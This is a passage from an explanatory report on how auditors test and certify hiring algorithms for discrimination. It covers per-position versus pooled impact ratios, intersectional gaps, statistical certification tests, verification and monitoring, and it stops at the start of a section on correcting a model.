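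pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and paid before it saw the findings. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has published the contract and the budget. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, but the Northeastern team also wrote a separate report without them. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judges the audit much more thorough than one that another hiring vendor, HireVue, had commissioned. It also points out that the Northeastern team did not disclose bias statistics for the finished models. Readers therefore learned that the models had met the rule in pymetrics' own test, but not by how much.

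### Four million applications, job by job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million real applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

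They first pooled all the applications. The software had recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. They then tested each position separately. A position counted as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in recommendation rates was unlikely to be due to chance.

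| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
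| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because one counts applicants and the other counts applications. Someone who applies for three jobs, one of which has adverse impact, is one affected applicant, but only a third of their applications are affected. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, reports that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions with adverse impact. In the paper, those percentages refer to applications, and the shares of applicants are higher.

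If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward. The Asian number is larger because pymetrics received many more Asian applications.

The gaps between men and women were much smaller. The software recommended 55.7% of men and 55.1% of women overall. It had adverse impact on women in 17 positions (1.8%) and on men in one.

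### How firm the 2026 figures are

A test that wrongly signals a difference one time in twenty would produce about 39 false alarms across 772 positions, even if the software treated everyone alike. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from the least to the most likely to be due to chance and sets a stricter standard when few of them are strong. On average, at most about 5% of the positions it flags should be false alarms, or around four of the 82. Without the correction, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants and 75 on Asian applicants.

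Some exaggeration may remain because the rule compares each group with the group that did best at that position, and a small group can do best by chance.

Missing data are a larger problem, because about 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. Following US guidance, the researchers also left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They expect their figures to understate the number of people affected, and they are probably right, because they could not count anyone whose race was missing. The percentages are less certain. The true share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6% if Black applicants who did well were more or less willing than others to state their race.

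The study also does not establish that pymetrics or its clients broke the law. The researchers did not know how well the applicants would have done the jobs, or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that would have served the employer about as well with a smaller gap. Their results concern one vendor's games and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

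### How both findings can be true

The Northeastern team and Bommasani and colleagues tested different people. The Northeastern team audited a check that pymetrics ran before deployment on a reference group of earlier players. Applicants for a particular job at a particular company may play the games differently from that group, so a model that satisfies the four-fifths rule in the check can still violate it in use.

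Wilson and colleagues saw this risk. They could not establish whether the reference group was representative of future applicants. They were partly reassured when pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants and replaced those that failed, but they had not audited those later tests. Their report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, reproduces a written procedure that requires a separate test for each position and location. The 2026 figures raise the question of how well pymetrics followed it, but Bommasani and colleagues do not trace what happened to the affected models afterwards.

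A certificate based on the 2020 audit could accurately have stated that pymetrics tested its models before deployment and that the tests worked as described. But an employer could easily have read it as a statement about the employer's own applicants.

### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI's example of the problem is a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 500 white and 500 Black applicants apply for each type of job.

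| Recommended | White applicants | Black applicants | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse job | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule against Black applicants for the finance job and against the other group for the warehouse job, but the pooled figures show perfect demographic parity. A higher selection rate for Black warehouse applicants does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

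Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap in one job even when no other job has an opposite gap. Suppose a vendor's software recommends half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants for each of nine jobs. For a tenth job with the same numbers of applicants, it recommends half of the white applicants but only a quarter of the Black applicants. The impact ratio for the tenth job is 0.50, while the pooled ratio is 0.95. The pymetrics figures look more like this example than like gaps that cancel out, since the software seldom disadvantaged white applicants enough to offset its effect on others.

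Sorting jobs into broad occupations can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. Bommasani and colleagues averaged the impact ratios of the positions within each occupational group, and the average fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. In computing and mathematics, the average for Black applicants was 0.81, but one in six of the 48 positions had adverse impact on them.

Pooling applicants across jobs can create a gap in selection rates that doesn't exist within any single job, for example if Black applicants mostly apply for the jobs that are hardest to get.

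US guidelines on employee selection call for assessing each job separately. This fits applicants' experience, because they apply for a particular job rather than to a vendor. New York's rules are less clear. They let a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and the city's worked example appears to combine all the data before calculating the ratios. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position.

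Pooled figures are still worth reporting because they can reveal a small gap that recurs across many jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of white and 45% of Black applicants for each of 100 jobs, and each job attracts 50 applicants from each group. The difference at any one job is only two or three people, which could easily be chance, but over all 100 jobs it adds up to 250 people out of 5,000 in each group, far more than chance would plausibly produce. A certifier should therefore test each job that has enough applicants, then pool similar jobs that use the same model, and publish both sets of results.

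### Applicants whom every employer rejects

An assessor can also group decisions by applicant. pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them for any job the person applies for over the next 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company. A person whose style of play does not suit the models may therefore fail repeatedly without knowing that the employers share a vendor.

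Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, the software rejected about 20 (4%) every time. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues also allowed for differences between positions and still found more such rejections than chance would produce. The group of 522 is small, but the researchers found the same pattern among people who had applied for fewer positions.

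In a second analysis, of the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies, repeated rejection was about as common as would be expected if the companies decided independently. This dataset differs in many ways, including the types of job, from the one in which employers shared a vendor, so the shared vendor may not explain the whole difference in repeated rejection.

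Testing each position separately cannot reveal that every model rejects the same people, because each position may still have a reasonable rejection rate and equal rates across groups. Discrimination law may not cover this problem either, since those people do not necessarily share a protected trait.

### Why a tool can pass for women and for Black people but fail Black women

The earlier example of four equal groups showed how a preference for white women and Black men can conceal a bias against Black women. But a tool does not have to favour anyone else for this to happen. Suppose the invented hiring tool had produced these results instead:

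| | Recommended | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 of 800 | 50% |
| White women | 400 of 800 | 50% |
| Black men | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Black women | 64 of 200 | 32% |

The selection rate for all women is 46%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.93 compared with men. The rate for all Black applicants is 41%, a ratio of 0.82 compared with white applicants. The tool passes both tests, but the ratio for Black women is 0.64. Neither test detects this because white women raise the average for women and Black men raise the average for Black applicants.

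A US federal court faced this problem in 1976, long before hiring software, in a case brought by Black women who had lost their jobs at General Motors. The company had hired white women for office work and Black men for the factory, and the court refused to let the plaintiffs combine their claims of race and sex discrimination. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case in 1989 when she introduced the term "intersectionality".

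pymetrics was interested in testing such combinations, according to Wilson and colleagues, but US regulators did not treat them as separate protected groups. The company might have had to choose a less accurate model to satisfy a standard that no regulation required, which could have exposed it to a legal challenge. New York's law has since made these combinations a compulsory part of every audit.

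Bommasani and colleagues also tested combinations of race and sex. They found adverse impact on Black women in 56 positions, which received 44% of the applications from Black women. For Black men, the figure was 35%. Both are well above the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, partly because the comparison is now with the most successful combination of race and sex, which sets a higher standard. These figures also depend on where people applied, so the higher one for Black women does not mean that the software treated them worse everywhere. Overall, the software recommended a slightly higher share of Black women (53%) than of Black men (52%).

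### Gender Shades and face recognition

The best-known study of intersectional bias in software is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program misclassified about 20% of the women, 22% of the people with darker skin, and 35% of the women with darker skin, but only 0.3% of the men with lighter skin.

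These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The companies released new versions, and when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from 21% to about 2%, and IBM's from 35% to 17%. Police also use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex.

More recent tests of identification have found a similar pattern. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on software that police used to search a national database of photographs. With a low threshold for declaring a match, the software wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people and 5.5% of those for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. A certifier who tested only by race would have reported a serious problem but missed that it mostly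 affected Black women.

### More groups than the data can support

A gap can go unnoticed in groups defined by three or four traits, just as it can in groups defined by two. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to produce a desired result. The general solution they proposed in 2018 is to test every subgroup that an assessor can define from the protected traits, such as Black women over 50. Grazioso and colleagues call this subgroup fairness.

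For selection rates, the condition is

share of applicants in subgroup g × |selection rate of g − selection rate of everyone| ≤ tolerance

In the table above, Black women are 10% of applicants, and their selection rate is 16 percentage points below the overall rate of 48%. Multiplying this gap by their share of applicants gives 1.6 points, so the tool passes if the tolerance is 2 points and fails if it is 1.

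The formula weights each gap by the subgroup's size because a very small subgroup can have an extreme selection rate by chance. This weighting also gives small minorities weaker protection. If Black women made up only 1% of the applicants and the tool still recommended 32% of them, the result would be about 0.2 points, which almost any tolerance would allow. A certifier who uses this measure should also publish the unweighted gaps.

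The number of subgroups grows quickly with each added trait. New York's audits use 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity. Adding five age bands raises this to 70, adding disability status raises it to 140, and adding six religious categories raises it to 840. The hiring tool's 2,000 applicants would then provide fewer than three people per combination on average. Each additional yes-or-no trait doubles the number of combinations, so the certifier would need twice as many applicants to keep the groups the same size.

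Kearns and colleagues train a second model to search for the subgroup with the largest violation, instead of checking the subgroups one by one. Such a search will nearly always find a violation, because among thousands of subgroups a few will have done badly by chance. The certifier should therefore confirm the result on applicants whose data the search did not use.

Grazioso and colleagues compromise by testing every combination of a few traits that the assessor selects. This is more practical for most certificates, provided the assessor has reasons for choosing those traits, such as evidence of past discrimination.

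Many schemes leave small groups out. The written procedure at pymetrics excludes any group that makes up less than 2% of the data for a position. An average position in the 2026 study received about 2,400 applications, so a group of 47 people could be excluded. A group below 2% for every position would never be tested, even if the vendor had thousands of applications from its members in total. Pooling applications across similar jobs could include these groups.

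### Asking applicants about their sex and ethnicity

A certifier can run these tests only if it knows who belongs to which group. The most direct method is to ask applicants, who can describe themselves more accurately than anyone else can, but many decline to answer, as New York's audits also showed. pymetrics told the Northeastern team that over 75% of players completed its optional survey, yet only 40% of the applicants in the 2026 data had a recorded race. One reason may be that each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask the question.

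The categories can also be a poor fit, as when pymetrics used US racial categories for applicants worldwide. An Asian applicant belongs to a minority in London but not in Mumbai, so a single figure for Asian applicants can combine people in very different positions. A European certifier would learn little from these categories about how a tool treats people of Turkish or Moroccan origin.

### Inferring group membership from names and addresses

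An assessor who has no record of a person's ethnicity can estimate it from their surname and address. The assessor starts with the ethnic make-up of people with that surname, then adjusts for the ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood. American regulators have used this method to examine lenders, which are generally not allowed to ask about race except on mortgage applications.

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood has four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 40 × 4 to 60, or 160 to 60, which is a probability of 73%. If the assessor labels everyone with this surname and neighbourhood as Black, 27% of the labels will be wrong. Using the probability as a weight instead avoids some of this error, but the calculation still assumes that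 surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

Errors in identifying applicants' sex can hide discrimination even when they are random. Suppose a certifier guesses the sex of the original hiring tool's applicants from their first names and gets 10% of the men and 10% of the women wrong. The group labelled as men contains 900 men and 100 women, and the tool recommended 488 of them. The group labelled as women contains 900 women and 100 men, and the tool recommended 392 of them. The impact ratio rises from 0.76 to just over 0.80, so the tool passes.

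Errors in estimating ethnicity are seldom random. The method tends to classify Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. Their education and careers may differ from those of other Black applicants, so the measured gap could be too large or too small. An assessor can check this by asking a sample of applicants their ethnicity and comparing their answers with the estimates.

### EU rules on using sensitive data to detect bias

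European data protection law makes it harder to test for discrimination by ethnicity than by sex. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of data. Grazioso and colleagues note that these include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The rule covers data that reveal ethnic origin, so it may also cover estimates of ethnicity based on surnames.

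The AI Act originally allowed the providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. An employer can therefore test a hiring tool on its own applicants, and does not have to rely on the vendor's results. The use must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

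- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation keeps a record of it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
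- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to limit the permission to what is strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text does so. Organisations may use the extended permission, but it does not oblige them to look for bias.

The ban on access by other parties makes independent certification harder. Article 4a mentions providers and users but not outside assessors, so read literally it would stop a company from showing applicants' ethnic data to a certifier. The certifier could instead write the test, have the company run it, and receive only the totals for each group. This resembles the solution in the DUO case, but there the data holder was Statistics Netherlands, which had no stake in the result. Without access to individual records, a certifier has to trust that the company ran the test on all its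 applicants and did not alter their group labels.

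## How much evidence a certificate needs and how long it holds

Even if a company runs the test honestly and reports correct totals, the certifier has to decide how much the totals prove. Suppose a hiring tool selects 100 of 200 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the sample is small, and another 300 applicants could have produced quite a different ratio. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.64 to 1.10, so the true ratio could be far below the threshold or slightly in women's favour.

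### Who benefits from thin data

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data make it implausible. Certifiers can choose among several null hypotheses, and data on the same 300 applicants lead to very different statements depending on the choice.

| Null hypothesis | Result | What a certificate could state |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio is 1 | Not rejected | No disparity was found |
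| The ratio is at least 0.80 | Not rejected | No violation was found |
| The ratio is below 0.80 | Not rejected | Nothing yet |

Under the first two hypotheses, the tool passes unless someone proves a problem, so a small sample helps the developer. If the tool had selected 10 of 20 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.40, but the gap would not be statistically significant. Under the third hypothesis, the developer has to show that the disparity is within tolerance, which is harder with a small sample.

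Testing for exact equality is also unfair to developers with a lot of data. If a tool selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49.5% of 100,000 women, the difference is statistically significant, although the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.99.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) therefore recommends equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two medicines have the same effect. The tool passes if the whole confidence interval lies inside the tolerance band and fails if it all lies outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. For the four-fifths rule, the band runs from 0.80 to 1.25. The paper uses a 90% confidence interval. For the 300 applicants, that interval runs from 0.67 to 1.05, which is only partly inside the band, so the verdict is insufficient information.

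The draft European bias standard also puts the burden of proof on the provider. Some companies already work in a similar way. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own health insurance software, uses a significance test only for screening and bases its verdict on a confidence interval and a tolerance band.

A drawback of the rule is that a small employer may never have enough applicants to pass. Such an employer could pool its data with other users of the same model for the same kind of job, or accept a certificate whose only finding is that the evidence is inconclusive.

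### Why the sample has to be thirty times larger

The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, because its sampling error is roughly symmetrical:

standard error = √((1 − 0.42) ÷ 42 + (1 − 0.50) ÷ 100) = 0.137

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.269, on either side of ln 0.84. Converting the ends back to ratios gives 0.64 and 1.10.

To raise the lower end of the interval to 0.80, the certifier would have to shrink the margin of 0.269 to 0.049, the distance between ln 0.84 and ln 0.80. The margin would then be 5.5 times smaller. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, this takes 5.5², or about 30, times as many people, which is about 9,100 applicants instead of 300.

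Even that assumes the larger sample gives a ratio of 0.84 again. If 0.84 is the true ratio, the measured ratio will be lower about half the time, and the tool will fail. For an 80% chance that the tool passes, the certifier would need about 62 times the original sample, or 18,600 people.

The closer the ratio is to the threshold, the more data the certifier needs. The table again assumes two men for every woman and a selection rate of 50% for men.

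| Measured ratio | Applicants needed to show it exceeds 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 0.82 | 37,000 |
| 0.84 | 9,100 |
| 0.90 | 1,400 |
| 1.00 | 350 |

A developer can therefore reduce the evidence needed for certification by building a tool with a smaller gap. A regulator can also reduce it by widening the tolerance, but then tools with larger gaps can be certified.

### Small groups and many groups

Estimating error rates takes even more data, because only some of the people in the sample count towards each rate. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, estimates that a test with 8,000 patients per group has a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The median subgroup in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the subgroup of Black uninsured patients had 30.

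For very small groups, even total exclusion may not be conclusive evidence of discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 10% of all applicants and none of the 28 Native American women who applied. Chance alone would produce this result about 5.2% of the time, just above the usual 5% significance threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes how to calculate the test's detection limit for any group size, so an auditor can tell in advance which groups are too small for the test to detect discrimination reliably.

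With many groups, some intervals will be wrong by chance. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) address this by bootstrapping, which means they repeatedly draw new samples from the audit data, measure how much the gaps vary, and widen the intervals until all of them are likely to be correct at once. They apply this standard when certifying groups. When flagging groups for possible harm, they only limit the expected share of false flags, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false alarm. In the COMPAS data, they searched 58 groups defined by race, sex and age for high false positive rates, and capped that share at 10%.

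The certifier also needs the right formula for the standard error. Huang and Hooker examined price quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, using postcode-level data. An insurer's software always returns the same price for the same profile, so the usual formulas, which assume random variation in prices, do not apply. A standard test for proxy discrimination flagged none of the insurers, while the corrected test flagged 16.

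### Certifying that no disparity was found

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, offer a faster alternative to the bootstrap. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses the groups and a measure, and gives every person in the sample the same weight.
2. A program finds the smallest change in the weights that would make every gap exactly zero.
3. The auditor calculates a statistic that shows how far the weights had to move.
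4. If chance could easily explain a move of that size, the auditor issues a certificate.

Take the 42 women selected out of 100, and treat the men's rate of 50% as known. To bring the women's rate up to 50%, the program gives each selected woman a weight of 0.50 ÷ 42 and each rejected woman 0.50 ÷ 58, instead of 1 ÷ 100. The statistic is

−2 × (42 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.42) + 58 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.58)) = 2.57

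The test statistic is below the critical value of 3.84, so the tool receives a "certificate of fairness". The certificate means only that the auditor found no disparity. In large samples, the method has at most a 5% chance of refusing a certificate to a tool with no gap, but it does not limit the chance of certifying an unfair tool.

The method assumes that the people in the sample are independent draws from one population and that no group is vanishingly small, but it does not require the data to follow a particular distribution. In simulations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gaps 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 observations, the simulations took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 with the new method and about two seconds with a simplified version. The simplified version was less accurate when there were many groups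 and fewer observations.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether COMPAS's higher-risk ratings were equally reliable for Black and white defendants. They estimated that the ratings were right 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points more often for Black defendants. The interval excludes zero, so COMPAS would not receive a certificate. But this interval treats the figure for white defendants as exact, although it comes from only 854 people. If chance is allowed for in both groups, the interval from ProPublica's counts runs from just below zero to 7.7 points, and COMPAS would narrowly have qualified.

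### Certifying a violation

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) test the hypothesis that the gap is within a tolerance, rather than that it is zero. The auditor fixes the tolerance and the harmful direction in advance. A program then finds the gap that best fits the data, first among gaps within the tolerance and then among gaps of any size in the harmful direction. If the first fits much worse than the second, the auditor declares a violation.

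In large samples, the chance of wrongly declaring a violation is at most 5%, and it approaches zero when the true gap is well inside the tolerance. This protects developers, but an auditor who does not declare a violation has not shown that the tool complies.

The result can depend on the tolerance. For COMPAS, the method puts the gap in reliability at 2.5 points or more, with 90% confidence. That is enough to show a violation of a 1-point tolerance but not of a 3-point one. Here too, the calculation treats the figure for white defendants as exact, and allowing for its uncertainty lowers the 2.5 points to about 1.3.

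The paper also proposes more sensitive tests for early warnings. In simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people each, every group's gap was exactly at the tolerance. The formal test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of these audits, and the most sensitive test did so in 90%. When every group exceeded the tolerance moderately, the formal test detected 12% of the violations and the most sensitive test detected 46%. An auditor might use the most sensitive test to decide where to collect more data, but should not publish its alerts as findings of discrimination.

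### Auditing one decision at a time

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query to a system, or may face a limit on queries. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, therefore let the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough:

1. The auditor submits a randomly chosen case and records the decision and the person's group.
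2. A program calculates how well the best gap outside the tolerance explains all the decisions so far, compared with the best gap inside it.
3. If the gap outside fits at least 16 times as well, the auditor rejects the tool. If the gap inside fits at least 4.75 times as well, the auditor accepts it.
4. Otherwise the auditor submits another case, up to a maximum of 4,000. If neither limit has been reached by then, the result is inconclusive.

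If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, a gap outside it fits the data from the 300 applicants only about 1.1 times as well as a gap inside it, so the auditor would continue.

The two limits come from a classical test with a 5% chance of rejecting a compliant tool and a 20% chance of accepting a non-compliant one. This favours developers, whereas Cherian and Candès consider false certificates the worse mistake. A certifier who agreed with them could swap the two error rates. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that the rates hold exactly in their setting.

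The tests used models that predict income and compared men and women with a tolerance of 5 points. The table shows the results for one type of model, with 20 runs per row, when the auditor saw only the model's decisions.

| Dataset and measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California census, selection rates | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
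| California census, true positive rates | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, true positive rates | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The audit detected large gaps easily but often used up its query budget when a gap was close to the tolerance. Access to the model's raw scores reduced the 2,349 queries to 708, but it did not consistently help with true positive rates. It also means that the auditor compares the groups' average scores instead of their shares above the cutoff, and two groups with the same average can have different shares.

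### Certificates as mathematical proofs

Computer scientists also use "certificate" for a proof that a model behaves in a certain way for every input in a stated range. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) explains the usual requirement, that changing a sensitive feature such as sex must not change the prediction. A local proof covers inputs near particular examples, and a global proof covers the whole input space. Either kind covers every case within its range, whereas a paired test checks only a sample of applications.

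One method computes bounds that contain every output a set of inputs could produce. Suppose a small neural network takes two inputs, an applicant's years of experience, e, and a value s that is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. One unit calculates e + 0.5s and another calculates e − 0.5s. The network adds the two results to get a score and recommends anyone who scores at least 11.8.

For an applicant with six years of experience, a simple verifier calculates a range for each unit. The first lies between 6 and 6.5 and the second between 5.5 and 6, so the score lies between 11.5 and 12.5. Because this range includes scores on both sides of the cutoff, the verifier cannot rule out that sex affects the decision.

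*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes verification with zonotopes, shapes that record how several numbers depend on the same input. In the example, the verifier stores the units as 6 + 0.5s and 6 − 0.5s. When it adds them, s cancels and the score is exactly 12. This proves that the tool recommends the applicant whatever their sex. The same calculation covers everyone with six to seven years of experience, whose scores lie between 12 and 14.

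Real networks have many layers, and the verifier has to approximate units that replace negative numbers with zero. The enclosure is then larger than the true set of outputs. The method is "sound but incomplete", meaning it never proves a false claim but may fail to prove a true one. Exact methods are often too slow for large networks.

Proofs can also cover a range of populations. Suppose the tool's true selection rates are 50% for men and 42% for women, and other women replace at most 2% of the female applicants. Even if the tool had selected all the women who left and rejects all the newcomers, the women's rate cannot fall below 40%. The impact ratio stays at 0.80 or above if the men's rate does not rise. Cherian and Candès also extend their statistical bounds to certain changes in the population, but those bounds hold only with a stated level of confidence.

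A proof that sex does not affect the decision is still a narrow result. The rule requiring five unbroken years of work would pass. The proof also does not show that the training labels were right. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) treats the fairness of the data separately from the fairness of the model, since data can contain both social and statistical bias. If the mix of applicants changes, a global proof remains valid for each individual, but the gap in selection rates may grow. The proof covers only the software's output, and recruiters may still favour men on the shortlist. An auditor can include their choices by measuring the final decisions, as Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*.

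### When a result expires

A test result applies to one version of a model, one cutoff and one population of applicants. If the developer retrains the model, the old model's decisions are no longer evidence about the new model's. Changing the cutoff can matter just as much. In the earlier example, the hiring tool's impact ratio was 0.82 with the cutoff at the median score but 0.60 for a shortlist of 200. An advertising campaign that attracts different applicants can also change the ratio, even if the software stays the same.

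Running the same model with different computer settings can also change the verdict. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested a language model that classified people's employment status from census records. When they ran it at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and computing time, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the model passed a 5-point tolerance it had previously failed. The study does not show that lower precision is fairer, because the evidence was already too weak to establish whether the gap was above or below 5 points. Smaller changes in the arithmetic altered some decisions but none of the verdicts in the main tests.

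A thorough audit can take several months, so starting again after every update is slow. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the owner tell the auditor which family of models it may switch to. The auditor then identifies the members of that family with the same gap in selection rates as the current model, and the owner can adopt any of them. The paper also proves that an auditor cannot identify all such models in some very flexible families. The approach preserves only the measure that the auditor examined, and only for the population that supplied the data.

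### Yearly audits and continuous monitoring

New York requires a new audit every year. A yearly audit gives the auditor time to collect a large sample and examine it carefully, but a fault that appears the day after an audit can affect applicants for a year. Continuous monitoring can reveal such a fault sooner if enough people apply.

Repeated testing also causes false alarms. Twelve separate monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The monitor can lower this chance by requiring stronger evidence for each alarm, but then takes longer to notice a real problem.

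Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply each month, and an update lowers the women's impact ratio to 0.70. A single test at the 5% level would typically need about four months of data to show that the ratio is below 0.80. A standard strict enough for twelve tests a year would need about nine months. An employer with ten times as many applicants would need about one month. Monitoring is therefore most useful to large employers and to vendors that can combine data on the same model and type of job.

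The two approaches work well together. Huang and Hooker list monitoring that can trigger a new audit as one of the remedies for a model that fails, and a certifier could require the same of models that pass. The certificate could expire after a year, or earlier if the developer changes the model or cutoff, or if the monitoring data cross a fixed limit.

### Access and preregistration

Developers often refuse to share models and training data, citing trade secrets. Cen and colleagues describe how this can defeat a discrimination claim in the United States, where the claimant may have to prove that a fairer model was possible. As a compromise, they propose that the developer provide only a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data. The claimant would also need test data, which both sides already use earlier in the case.

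An auditor who sees only data or metrics that the developer has selected can reach the wrong verdict. Several rules reduce this risk:

- The auditor draws the sample from a complete log of decisions and can query the system that applicants actually face.
- Before anyone sees the results, the auditor files a dated plan that names the groups, metric, tolerance, null hypothesis and sample size.
- The plan also lists the numerical settings to test, and the auditor reports how the verdict varies among them, as Zhang and Chu recommend.
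- The auditor records the time and model version for each output and stores a digital fingerprint of the dataset, so that others can detect later changes. Huang and Hooker include this step in their protocol.

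## Correcting a model that fails and what the correction costs

The hypothetical hiring tool recommended 500 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, so its impact ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Its developer can raise the ratio by changing the training data, the training goal or the cutoffs. These methods differ in who ends up worse off and in whether employers may legally use them in the United States.

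### Reweighting the data

Kamiran and Calders published a standard method in 2012 that gives some training records more influence than others:

weight = (share of people in the group × share with the label) ÷ share with both

Suppose the training data have the same make-up as the applicants. Half are women, 40% of all applicants are qualified, and qualified women make up 15% of the total. A qualified woman's record has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or 1.33. The weights are 0.86 for unqualified women, 0.80 for qualified men and 1.20 for unqualified men. In the weighted data, 40% of each sex are qualified, so a hobby that indicates an applicant's sex but has no other bearing on the job doesn't help the model predict who is qualified.

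Reweighting does not guarantee any particular impact ratio. A feature that predicts performance within each sex keeps its influence, and if it is more common among men, a gap between the sexes remains. The developer has to retrain the model and test it again.

### Penalising the gap during training

A training program normally looks for the model with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the recorded outcomes. The developer can add a constraint in the form of a penalty for unequal treatment, as Cen and colleagues do in their experiments:

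total = loss + λ × gap between the groups' average scores

The developer chooses λ, the weight that multiplies the gap before it is added to the loss. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.12, while model B has a loss of 0.51 and a gap of 0.06. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.512 for A and 0.516 for B, so the program selects A. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 0.536 and 0.528, so it selects B. By training models with many values of λ, the developer can see how much predictive quality is lost with each reduction in the gap.

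The program needs to know each person's sex during training, but the finished model does not need it to score an applicant.

### Changing the cutoffs

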